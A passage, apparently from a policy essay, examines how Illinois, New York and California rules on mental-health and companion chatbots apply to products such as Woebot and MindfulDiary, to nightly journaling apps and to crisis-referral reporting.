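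Wellness products can be equally hard to distinguish from treatments. Campellone and colleagues describe the Woebot versions in their trial as investigational medical devices, not cleared by the FDA and available only in approved research. Spring Health calls its product a "mental wellness" chatbot, yet its pilot recruited people with symptoms of anxiety or depression and measured whether those symptoms improved. Two apps could present the same questions to a user but face different rules because one is marketed as a treatment for depression and the other as support for reflection.

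Illinois's law stops licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with their clients, so a clinic there might not be able to offer a diary app like MindfulDiary, whose conversations psychiatrists can check. The clinic's patients could still download a self-help diary that no clinician sees.

The reminders required by these laws are also poorly suited to nightly journaling. Someone who writes for ten minutes every evening spends about 60 hours a year with the app without ever reaching a three-hour reminder. In New York they would still see the notice at the start, but they would learn from it only that the app isn't human.

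Both companion laws require an app to refer users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but neither requires it to act on nightly brooding. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made. Those counts will measure how often apps displayed a hotline, but not how many people called it or whether anyone answered.
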